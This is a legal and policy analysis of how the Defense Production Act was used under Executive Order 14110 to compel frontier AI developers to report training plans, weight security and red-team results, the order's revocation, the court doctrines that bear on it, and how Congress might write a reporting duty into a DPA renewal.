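# Replacing the Defense Production Act with a statute for frontier AI reporting

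## How the Defense Production Act was used to make AI developers report

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law, renewed periodically, that lets the President direct and support private industry for national defense. In October 2023 President Biden used it in a new way. His Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress could create a similar duty by statute, either when it renews the DPA or in a separate bill, but it would have to decide who reports, what, when, to whom and under what penalty. The 2023 scheme settled most of these points in the executive order, which relied on a short, old provision of the DPA.

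Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, and at first the government used it only for defense production in the narrow sense. Four of its original seven titles have since lapsed, according to the Institute for Law and AI's memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Of the remaining three, Title I lets the President make companies prioritize certain contracts, Title III authorizes purchases, loans and subsidies to build industrial capacity, and Title VII contains general provisions, including Section 705. Congress has also broadened the definition of "national defense" several times to include energy, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, federal agencies used Title I to have companies make masks and ventilators on a government timetable.

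### What Section 705 allows

Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President obtain information from "any person", which includes companies. The President may do this by regulation, by subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence or testify) "or otherwise", which could include even a simple questionnaire. The President can also inspect people's books and premises, take their testimony under oath, and require them to keep records and file reports.

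The purpose clause is tighter. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the DPA itself, so Section 705 is not a general license to investigate an industry. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defense. The legal dispute over the 2023 order is mainly about whether reports on AI safety fit either purpose. Before the government can use the power, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must have assurance that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data.

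Information that a company supplies under the Act becomes confidential if the President deems it so or the company requests confidential treatment. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that keeping it secret would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully leaks the information faces the same maximum punishment as a company that willfully withholds it.

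That punishment is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment for up to one year, or both. It requires a criminal conviction and proof that the refusal was willful. Section 705 has no civil fine. Congress raised the criminal fine from $1,000 in 1992 and has not changed it since. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), and the prison term could deter only individuals. Going to court over a subpoena is probably more practical for the government. If someone defies the subpoena, a federal district court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 of the DPA separately allows the government to seek an injunction.

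### From the President to the Bureau of Industry and Security

President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates most of the President's DPA powers to federal agencies. Section 104(d) of the order directs the Secretary of Commerce to analyze industries and assess how well they can support the national defense. Section 802 delegates the President's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, to the heads of agencies that carry out delegated work under the DPA, and allows them to delegate those powers further. It expressly mentions the subpoena power in Section 705 of the DPA, but in connection with other parts of the order (contract priorities, industrial subsidies and reports on defense trade), not the industry analyses. CommerceTransferred its authority to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which carries out the department's industrial base surveys.

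An industrial base survey is a mandatory questionnaire on the state of a defense-relevant industry. Under *15 CFR Part 702*, the regulation that governs these surveys, BIS sends each recipient a letter explaining the survey's objectives, and the recipient must return a complete response by the stated deadline. A company that gives aggregate figures when BIS asked for specifics has not complied. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer is no excuse for withholding information, because the statutory duty overrides private contracts. BIS treats every response as confidential, even if the company doesn't request it. BIS may exempt some recipients, including firms with no physical presence in the United States and firms less than a year old. The exemption for new firms could matter in AI, where new companies raise large sums quickly.

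BIS surveys usually cover facilities, suppliers, employment, finances and research spending. LawAI describes past surveys as snapshots of an industry at a particular time, and cites a recent assessment of information and communications technology supply chains that ended in February 2022. BIS had last assessed the US artificial intelligence sector in 1994.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

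The order, which the Federal Register (2023) published on November 1, 2023, gave Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". It did not cite Section 705 by number. LawAI inferred from the wording, and from later statements by Commerce, that the order relied mainly on Section 705. BIS confirmed this when it proposed a regulation in 2024.

The first duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health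 and safety. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it to users with safeguards.

Companies had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- Their current and planned training and development of such models, with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process.
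- Who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.
- How the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

The red-team results were supposed to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. The passage required companies only to disclose results, not to run new tests.

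The second duty concerned hardware and applied more broadly than the first. Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included owners who rented out the machines and never trained a model.

A company cannot easily know in advance whether a model will meet a definition based on dangerous abilities. The order therefore required Commerce to define technical conditions for coverage, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and it set interim numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce did so. The main measure was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this total before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger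 for a legal duty, but it measures a model's danger only indirectly.

The interim threshold for a model was training that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (calculations on whole numbers or on numbers stored in a format that allows fractional parts). For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

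The order's second duty applied to clusters that could train a model above the first threshold within weeks. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. The authority for that part was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the DPA.

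### The 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government of* (2024), a law firm's client note from the same day, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the DPA this way. The administration declared the task complete on January 29. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the DPA to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results", and that the same companies had to report large computing clusters.

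The companies' tests were not yet comparable. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) reported that the companies had committed to a set of test categories but did not have to follow a common standard, because NIST had yet to write one. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could help the government find this out, but Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to hold back a release.

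Very little is public about what the companies sent. BIS later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not name the companies or describe their answers. This is unsurprising given the confidentiality rule in Section 705, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the reports were useful.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order demanded ongoing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent regulation, a new Section 702.7 in its survey rules. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal on September 11 with a month for public comment. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a covered person would have had to email BIS about any "applicable activities" under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to fix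 an incomplete filing and 7 days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

The questions had to address the three subjects listed in the executive order and a fourth, which was any other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS presented all four as mandated by the order, but the order lists only three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about almost anything to do with a covered model.

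BIS kept 10^26 operations as the reporting threshold for models and applied it to any training run, finished or planned. It counted each multiply-accumulate step (multiplying two numbers, then adding a third) as two operations, which matters to a company near the threshold because counting each step as one would halve its total. Its definition of training included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run. Models built on biological data would be covered by a separate survey. For clusters, BIS raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, kept the 10^20 figure, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

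BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have had to report, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the January survey had probably gathered more about plans than about finished models. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's working time. The proposal added no new penalty, so the $10,000 fine and the year in prison from Section 705 would have applied.

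BIS justified the reporting requirements in terms of industrial supply. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, BIS said, how many US companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defense work, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also tied the red-team results to defense planning, because the government might have to invest in countermeasures if adversaries might use these models to develop weapons.

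### Revocation and what was left

BIS had not finalized the rule when the administration changed. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Section 2(ggg) of that order revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to Commerce to require reports.

The proposed rule never took effect. On July 20, 2026, Part 702 still ended at Section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of its commerce regulations. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal. There is no public sign that companies kept reporting after the revocation, and by then no regulation or order required them to report on a regular schedule. This doesn't prove that reporting stopped, because BIS would also keep any answers to a later survey confidential.

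The revocation did not change Section 705, and BIS kept its general survey rules. BIS could therefore, in principle, send AI developers another questionnaire without a new executive order on AI, as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force. The Trump administration has so far preferred cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the cybersecurity provisions of Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, as an attempt to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without formal licensing or clearance before release.

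## Whether Section 705 was a sound legal basis

No court appears to have ruled on the 2023 reporting requirement. LawAI, writing while the order was in force, knew of no lawsuit against it, and President Trump's revocation of the order left companies with nothing to challenge. There is also little precedent on the rest of the DPA. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, explains that no president since Truman has used the Act disruptively enough to provoke much litigation. Any assessment of the requirement therefore has to rely on the Act's text and history, and on Supreme Court decisions about other statutes. On that evidence, Section 705 probably supported some but not all of what the government asked for.

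### The objections from text and history

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues in detail against the requirement. The argument begins with the Act's declaration of policy, which is about maintaining the productive capacity and supply of the domestic industrial base. On this reading, Section 705 covers only information that helps the President secure goods and services for national defense. AI was not in short supply, and the order required information about models rather than goods.

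The DPA covers more than production. Since 1988, Title VII has also let the President restrict business by blocking foreign takeovers of US companies on security grounds. Some critics make the broader claim that the DPA is about production, "not restriction", but LawAI calls this legally dubious, and a duty to report restricts very little anyway. Mehra's narrower point still holds, because the takeover power has its own section of the Act, while a demand under Section 705 needs a link to some function of the DPA.

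Mehra also argues that Congress confined "national defense" to specific fields. The definition covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure. Mehra takes these to involve immediate and foreseeable threats, which would exclude speculative harms from future AI models. But the definition does not mention immediacy, and governments stockpile and prepare for emergencies because they don't know what is coming. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. Another public objection was that AI presents no national emergency. LawAI finds this dubious as well, and the Act expressly provides for defense requirements in peacetime.

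The historical argument against the AI order is that presidents have used the DPA for tangible goods in a crisis. Truman and Eisenhower used it for defense contracts and minerals, Ford for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump and Biden for vaccines and ventilators. Mehra counts the orders on meat-processing plants and baby formula, Biden's planning for future pandemics, and the AI order as overreach. However, Congress has widened the Act to keep up with events. It added energy production to the definition of "national defense" in 1980, after Ford and Carter had used the DPA for energy projects, and later added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. Most of these examples also involve orders and subsidies under Titles I and III, so they are weak evidence of what information the government may collect under Title VII.

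Mehra's last objection is that the order pursued aims unrelated to defense, such as reducing bias and labeling AI-generated content. But the passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 required reports on dual-use foundation models, which the order defined elsewhere by dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Mehra has a stronger argument in suspecting that the government wanted the reports partly to inform future regulation, which is not a purpose of the DPA.

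Mehra argues that a revised order could compel disclosure lawfully if it had a concrete "nexus" with defense capabilities, addressed specific threats and met tangible defense needs. Courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The nexus test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down an order that President Clinton had issued under a government procurement statute. The court did so because the order conflicted with federal labor law, not because it lacked a nexus, so the case is weaker support for the test than Mehra's account suggests. Still, the text of Section 705 contains a similar test, which requires that the information help to enforce or administer the Act.

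### Peacetime collection and continuing reports

LawAI raises a different concern, that the requirement was unusual. BIS's earlier surveys were one-off, whereas the order required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. LawAI thinks this raises a potentially troubling question of executive overreach, and cites a 1992 remark by President George H. W. Bush.

In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) objected only to using Section 705 for a new database on American businesses that Congress had ordered. Bush wrote that collecting the data this way "would intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of business owners and workers. He told agencies to ask for the data voluntarily, and not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive techniques for this purpose without the President's specific approval. But he accepted that the law permitted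 these methods, and he left Section 705 available for other DPA programs. His remark is therefore evidence of presidential restraint, but it is little evidence of the law's limits.

Section 705 also sets no limit on how often the President may require reports, so its text does not rule out continuing ones. A court might still ask why a study of industrial capacity needs quarterly updates with no end date. BIS could have answered that AI capabilities change within months. That is a reasonable argument for repeating a survey, but a weaker one for asking about every subject each time.

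### Two requests compared

Suppose BIS asks the companies that supply parts and materials for advanced chips what they make, how much more they could make and which foreign suppliers they depend on. The answers would help the President decide which companies could fill a priority order under Title I, and whether a shortfall justifies a subsidy under Title III. In March 2023, for instance, President Biden authorized Title III spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. The survey is also plainly a study of the industrial base, and chips for weapons and power grids fall within the definition of national defense. BIS still runs such surveys. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of War were preparing to survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defense.

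Now suppose BIS requires an AI developer to send in all its red-team results every quarter. The link to the Act depends on the test:

- Results on reliability, or on how easily an enemy could sabotage a model, help the government judge whether industry can supply AI that is fit for military use. This is close to an ordinary industrial base study.
- Results on cyberattacks bear on protecting critical infrastructure, which is part of national defense. Section 705 also requires a DPA function, and the best candidate is probably Title III support for defensive technology. BIS made a similar argument in 2024 about investing in countermeasures.
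- Results on biological weapons fit homeland security and emergency preparedness. They could guide purchases of vaccines or protective equipment, but only if officials actually used them that way.
- Results on whether a model can replicate itself or deceive its developer are the hardest to place. They may matter greatly for safety, but it is unclear which order, subsidy or purchase they would inform.

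A question therefore has to do more than fit the definition of national defense. The government would have had its weakest case for BIS's proposed catch-all question on any other safety or security risk, because it is not tied to any particular DPA function. A court could have upheld some questions and rejected others.

### How a court might have approached it

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic or political significance. Mehra thinks the AI order might have involved such a power. Companies would have had to pay for compliance and might have delayed products. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, a sign of the subject's political importance.

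The economic part of this argument is weak. Ward notes that the Court applied the doctrine to a student loan program costing at least $469 billion, about ten times the $50 billion at stake in an earlier case. Ward warns against treating these figures as thresholds, but the cost of AI reporting is far below both. Even at $1,000 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected reporting to take would cost $5 million, a ten-thousandth of the smaller figure. The political significance of AI is harder to dismiss, although a duty to report is modest compared with a power to block models.

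The U.S. Supreme Court considered another emergency law more recently, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) therefore describes the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the decision.

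The tariff case can be used both for and against Section 705. Roberts cited the fact that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century as a reason to rule against the government, and open-ended reporting on AI safety was similarly new. But the Court also stressed that tariffs were missing from that law's long list of powers. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, so the dispute is over what they can be used for.

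BIS could not have counted on much deference from the courts on that question. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Ward expects this to encourage lawsuits over the DPA, but also cites the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who predicts smaller effects in foreign relations. Congress can still give officials discretion under *Loper Bright*, and the words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" in Section 705 seem to do so. A judge would probably have decided independently what counts as administering the DPA, then given the President some latitude over which information was useful for that purpose.

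The First Amendment raises a separate problem, because freedom of speech includes some freedom not to speak. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to make businesses include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising (*Zauderer*, 1985), but it is unclear whether the same lenient test covers reports to an agency. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, reasoning that it probably forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. Training plans and test results are more factual, and Section 705 would keep them confidential, so requiring AI companies to report them looks legally safer. Requiring a company to give its opinion of its model's risks to society would be more open to challenge.

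### What the executive branch sought in 2026

The Trump administration first turned to a stronger part of the DPA than Section 705. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) inferred that Hegseth meant Title I, which can force companies to accept contracts, and called this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. The Biden order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it did not settle what the government could demand. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, for example, would raise a much harder First Amendment question than requiring it to report does.

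In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the administration began to consider reviewing such models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require such reviews. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and found that handing over a model "does not fit neatly" into the DPA either. In their view, the information power exists to find weak points in supply chains. Section 705 does let the President inspect a company's property, so the government would have had an argument, but it would have faced the same purpose test as in 2023. Ball and Frazier preferred voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the James Madison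 Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for such tests since 2024, and many other leading labs joined in May 2026.

President Trump chose a program that was voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order cites no particular statute and states that it does not authorize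 mandatory licensing or clearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. In a June 12 letter, it told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The legal theory was that giving a foreign national access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this theory because users receive a model's answers, not its weights or source code. A company sued on June 23, partly on this ground.

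OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 in a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. The administration approved a wider launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning Center considers the program voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by October 13. On September 29, the White House unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. The vice president praised cooperating with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry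 accord* (Robles, 2026).

The government thus obtained early access to models and influence over their release through requests and a doubtful use of export law. This was much more than the 2023 order required. A company that might face export controls has good reason to agree to a request, whether or not a court would uphold those controls.

### What a new statute would fix

Congress could fix the doubt about scope by stating which developers must report, what they must report on and why. The government would then no longer have to present a question about deception or self-replication as a study of industrial supply. Clear wording would also answer most of the major questions argument and leave less for a court to interpret after *Loper Bright*.

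A statute would also last longer than an executive order, since a new president cannot repeal it. But Congress would have to make reporting mandatory. If the law merely allowed an agency to collect reports, a president could tell the agency not to, much as Bush did with Section 705 in 1992.

The First Amendment would apply to a statute as it did to the order, although Congress could reduce the risk by asking for facts and keeping them confidential. A statute also would not by itself give an agency staff who can understand the reports. Mehra warns that agencies may depend on the companies for expertise and write rules that large firms can meet but startups cannot. Mehra also doubts that Congress would act, because it had considered more than 120 AI bills by early 2025 and passed only a handful, mostly as part of larger packages.

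This record is part of the case for keeping the general power. BIS sent its first AI survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, and it could change its questions as the technology changed, while Congress might take years to update a threshold. Ward similarly argues that planners of military mobilization need flexibility for unforeseen problems, but recommends that Congress clarify the DPA's wording before a crisis. Others would rather narrow the power. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called for tighter definitions, and in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects to the Act's "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

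Congress could require regular reports from frontier developers and keep Section 705 for urgent or unexpected questions. It should then state that the new duty does not limit Section 705, because a court might otherwise infer that Congress meant the specific law to replace the general one for AI.

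## Granting the power when the Defense Production Act is renewed

Most of the DPA expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Act has had this sunset clause since 1950, and by August 2026 Congress had renewed its provisions at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is about once every 17 months. Each renewal gives members a chance to amend the Act, such as by requiring AI developers to report.

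Congress can also shrink the Act when renewing it. In 1953, it let four titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Section 705 needs renewal, unlike a few permanent provisions such as Section 721, on foreign takeovers. By its terms, Section 705 remains usable for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, so a lapse might not end the power at once. But the sunset clause makes no exception for those two years, and a company could refuse to answer a survey on that ground.

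### The recent deadlines

The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a 42-day gap in government funding began. On November 12, President Trump signed a law ending the gap (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). The same law extended the Act to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December, Congress used the annual defense bill to extend it again, to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated 2026).

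The latest extension came in a stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which the President signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the DPA's sunset date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 and changes nothing else in the act. The bill passed the House by 370 to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to the American Public Power Association.

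The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 could include a longer renewal of the DPA. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Two Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee had filed amendments to the House bill in June. Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed attaching a full rewrite of the DPA (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Nine days later French Hill of Arkansas, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, drafted a much shorter amendment with the same title (2026). It would extend the DPA to 2031 without changing its powers. It would also delete several references to the DPA elsewhere in the defense bill, perhaps to keep the subject in Hill's committee. It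 is unclear whether the House adopted either amendment.

Unless Congress extends the Act again, it expires on December 11, a week before the 119th Congress is due to adjourn. Bills still pending when that Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Another short extension would therefore leave any AI clause to the next Congress.

### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

Davidson's rewrite began as a separate bill, H.R. 7688, which he introduced on February 25, 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on March 4, according to wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and filed its report on April 15. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. H.R. 7688 would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), does not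 require AI developers to report, and the Congressional Research Service's overview describes no such requirement.

The bill would still affect any future AI survey by narrowing Section 705. It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion," from the purpose clause, leaving only "necessary", and would require information for studies of the industrial base to be "essential". The Congressional Research Service's overview does not mention this narrowing, which probably matters more than the higher fines. The deleted words are the government's best evidence that Congress left the choice of information to the President. Without them, a court would have more reason to decide for itself whether BIS needed particular information, such as the results of self-replication tests, for which the government already had a weak case.

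Two other provisions could help the government a little. The bill would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the case for collecting test results related to biological weapons. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would have to consider AI when choosing which technologies to study, and would analyze their effects on activities essential to national defense. It could not demand information from companies itself, but BIS could argue that it needed to survey AI developers to support the analysis.

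The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for a company that willfully withholds information or an official who leaks it. It would not change the prison term or add a civil fine. Even the higher fine would be very small for a frontier AI company, so the government would probably still rely on subpoenas.

The bill would also forbid using Section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines broadly enough to include details that could cause an individual "embarrassment" or "inconvenience". This would rarely affect reports on training plans or computing clusters. But if a developer's evidence of misuse included an identifiable user's conversations, the developer would have to remove the identifying details before reporting it.

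Finally, anyone challenging an action under the DPA would have to sue in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. An AI company could not look for a more favorable court elsewhere, and one ruling would probably settle the matter nationally unless the Supreme Court took the case.

### AI in the renewal debate

Hegseth's threat against Anthropic came the day before Davidson introduced H.R. 7688. Pentagon officials brought up the DPA during negotiations with the company but never invoked it, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

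The dispute reached the renewal debate through an amendment by Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley. He proposed forbidding agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The committee rejected the amendment 16 to 25, with support following party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The bill itself then passed 41 to 0, so the amendment's supporters apparently voted for the bill anyway.

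The dispute seems to have had little effect on the bill beyond this. H.R. 7688 would allow the President to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, although a president can easily declare a national emergency. Davidson introduced the bill so soon after the threat that the limit may have had nothing to do with Anthropic.

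Liccardo's amendment was about retaliation, but the objections to it suggest how the committee might receive a reporting clause. Davidson called the amendment "out of place" in a bill that is usually bipartisan, and said the House had not "figured out what to do on artificial intelligence". Hill said the DPA "should be trying to manage scarcity", and collecting safety test results is hard to reconcile with that purpose. He also worried that the amendment would undercut government authority, but a reporting clause would add to that authority. Both said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

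Few people seem to have proposed amending the DPA either to include AI reporting or to expressly forbid it. Mehra came close by describing a disclosure requirement that the Act could support, but envisioned a revised executive order rather than an amendment. The tighter definitions that the National Taxpayers Union calls for would limit AI reporting only indirectly. Grabow is mainly concerned that administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries.

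Some members of Congress have put AI provisions in the annual defense bill instead. An amendment by Representative Foushee, which the House Rules Committee published in June, would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. In March, Senate Democrats were considering legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios. Unlike a reporting clause, which covers what developers tell the government, these proposals concern the government's own use of AI.

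### What an AI clause would have to specify

An AI clause could be fairly short, because Section 705 already provides for records, inspections and subpoenas. It should begin by stating that developers must report the information even if it isn't necessary for some other function of the DPA. Otherwise the dispute over the 2023 order would start again.

Congress would then have to define the covered developers and the event that triggers a report. The 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to use fewer operations. Congress could write a number into the Act and expressly let the Commerce Department change it, or add a second trigger based on what a model can do. Compute could then trigger early reports on training plans, and test results could trigger later ones.

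The clause should list what the reports must contain, including results on deception and self-replication if Congress wants them. It should also specify whether developers must run particular tests or only disclose the tests they choose to run. Under the 2023 order, a company that ran fewer tests had fewer results to report. If Congress does not want to mandate tests, it could at least require developers to disclose which tests from a standard set they skipped.

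Quarterly reports may be fine for training plans, but thefts and similar events need to be reported within days. Under the schedule BIS proposed in 2024, if someone had stolen a model's weights on January 16, BIS might not have learned of it until mid-May unless it asked earlier. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, has a category for such events, "critical safety incidents".

An AI clause could make the reports confidential without companies having to request it, and could name the other agencies, such as CAISI, that may see them. It could also require a yearly public summary that doesn't identify companies, so that outsiders could judge whether the reports were useful.

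The permitted uses of the reports would probably be the hardest part to agree on. After the Anthropic dispute, a developer might reasonably fear that the Pentagon would read its report and then use Title I to demand the model. Congress could bar agencies from using the reports to support such orders or to exclude a company from government business. It could still allow them to use the reports for defense planning and countermeasures and, if it wants, for designing future regulation. But an absolute bar might stop the government from acting on a report that revealed an urgent danger, so an emergency exception seems sensible.

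### Advantages and drawbacks of this route

The main advantage of using the renewal is that Congress has to take it up. Most AI bills never reach a vote, but Congress extended the DPA three times between November 2025 and September 2026. BIS also has existing authority to run surveys, rules for handling the answers, and some experience with AI developers. A separate bill might have to create much of this.

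The deadline helps less than it seems to, because it also encourages Congress to change only the Act's expiration date. Congress did that in H.R. 6500, and Hill proposed doing the same in the defense bill. An AI clause would have a better chance in a full rewrite such as H.R. 7688, but Congress can put off a full rewrite for years. If Congress extended the Act to 2031 without an AI clause, members could still add one before then, but without a deadline to help them.

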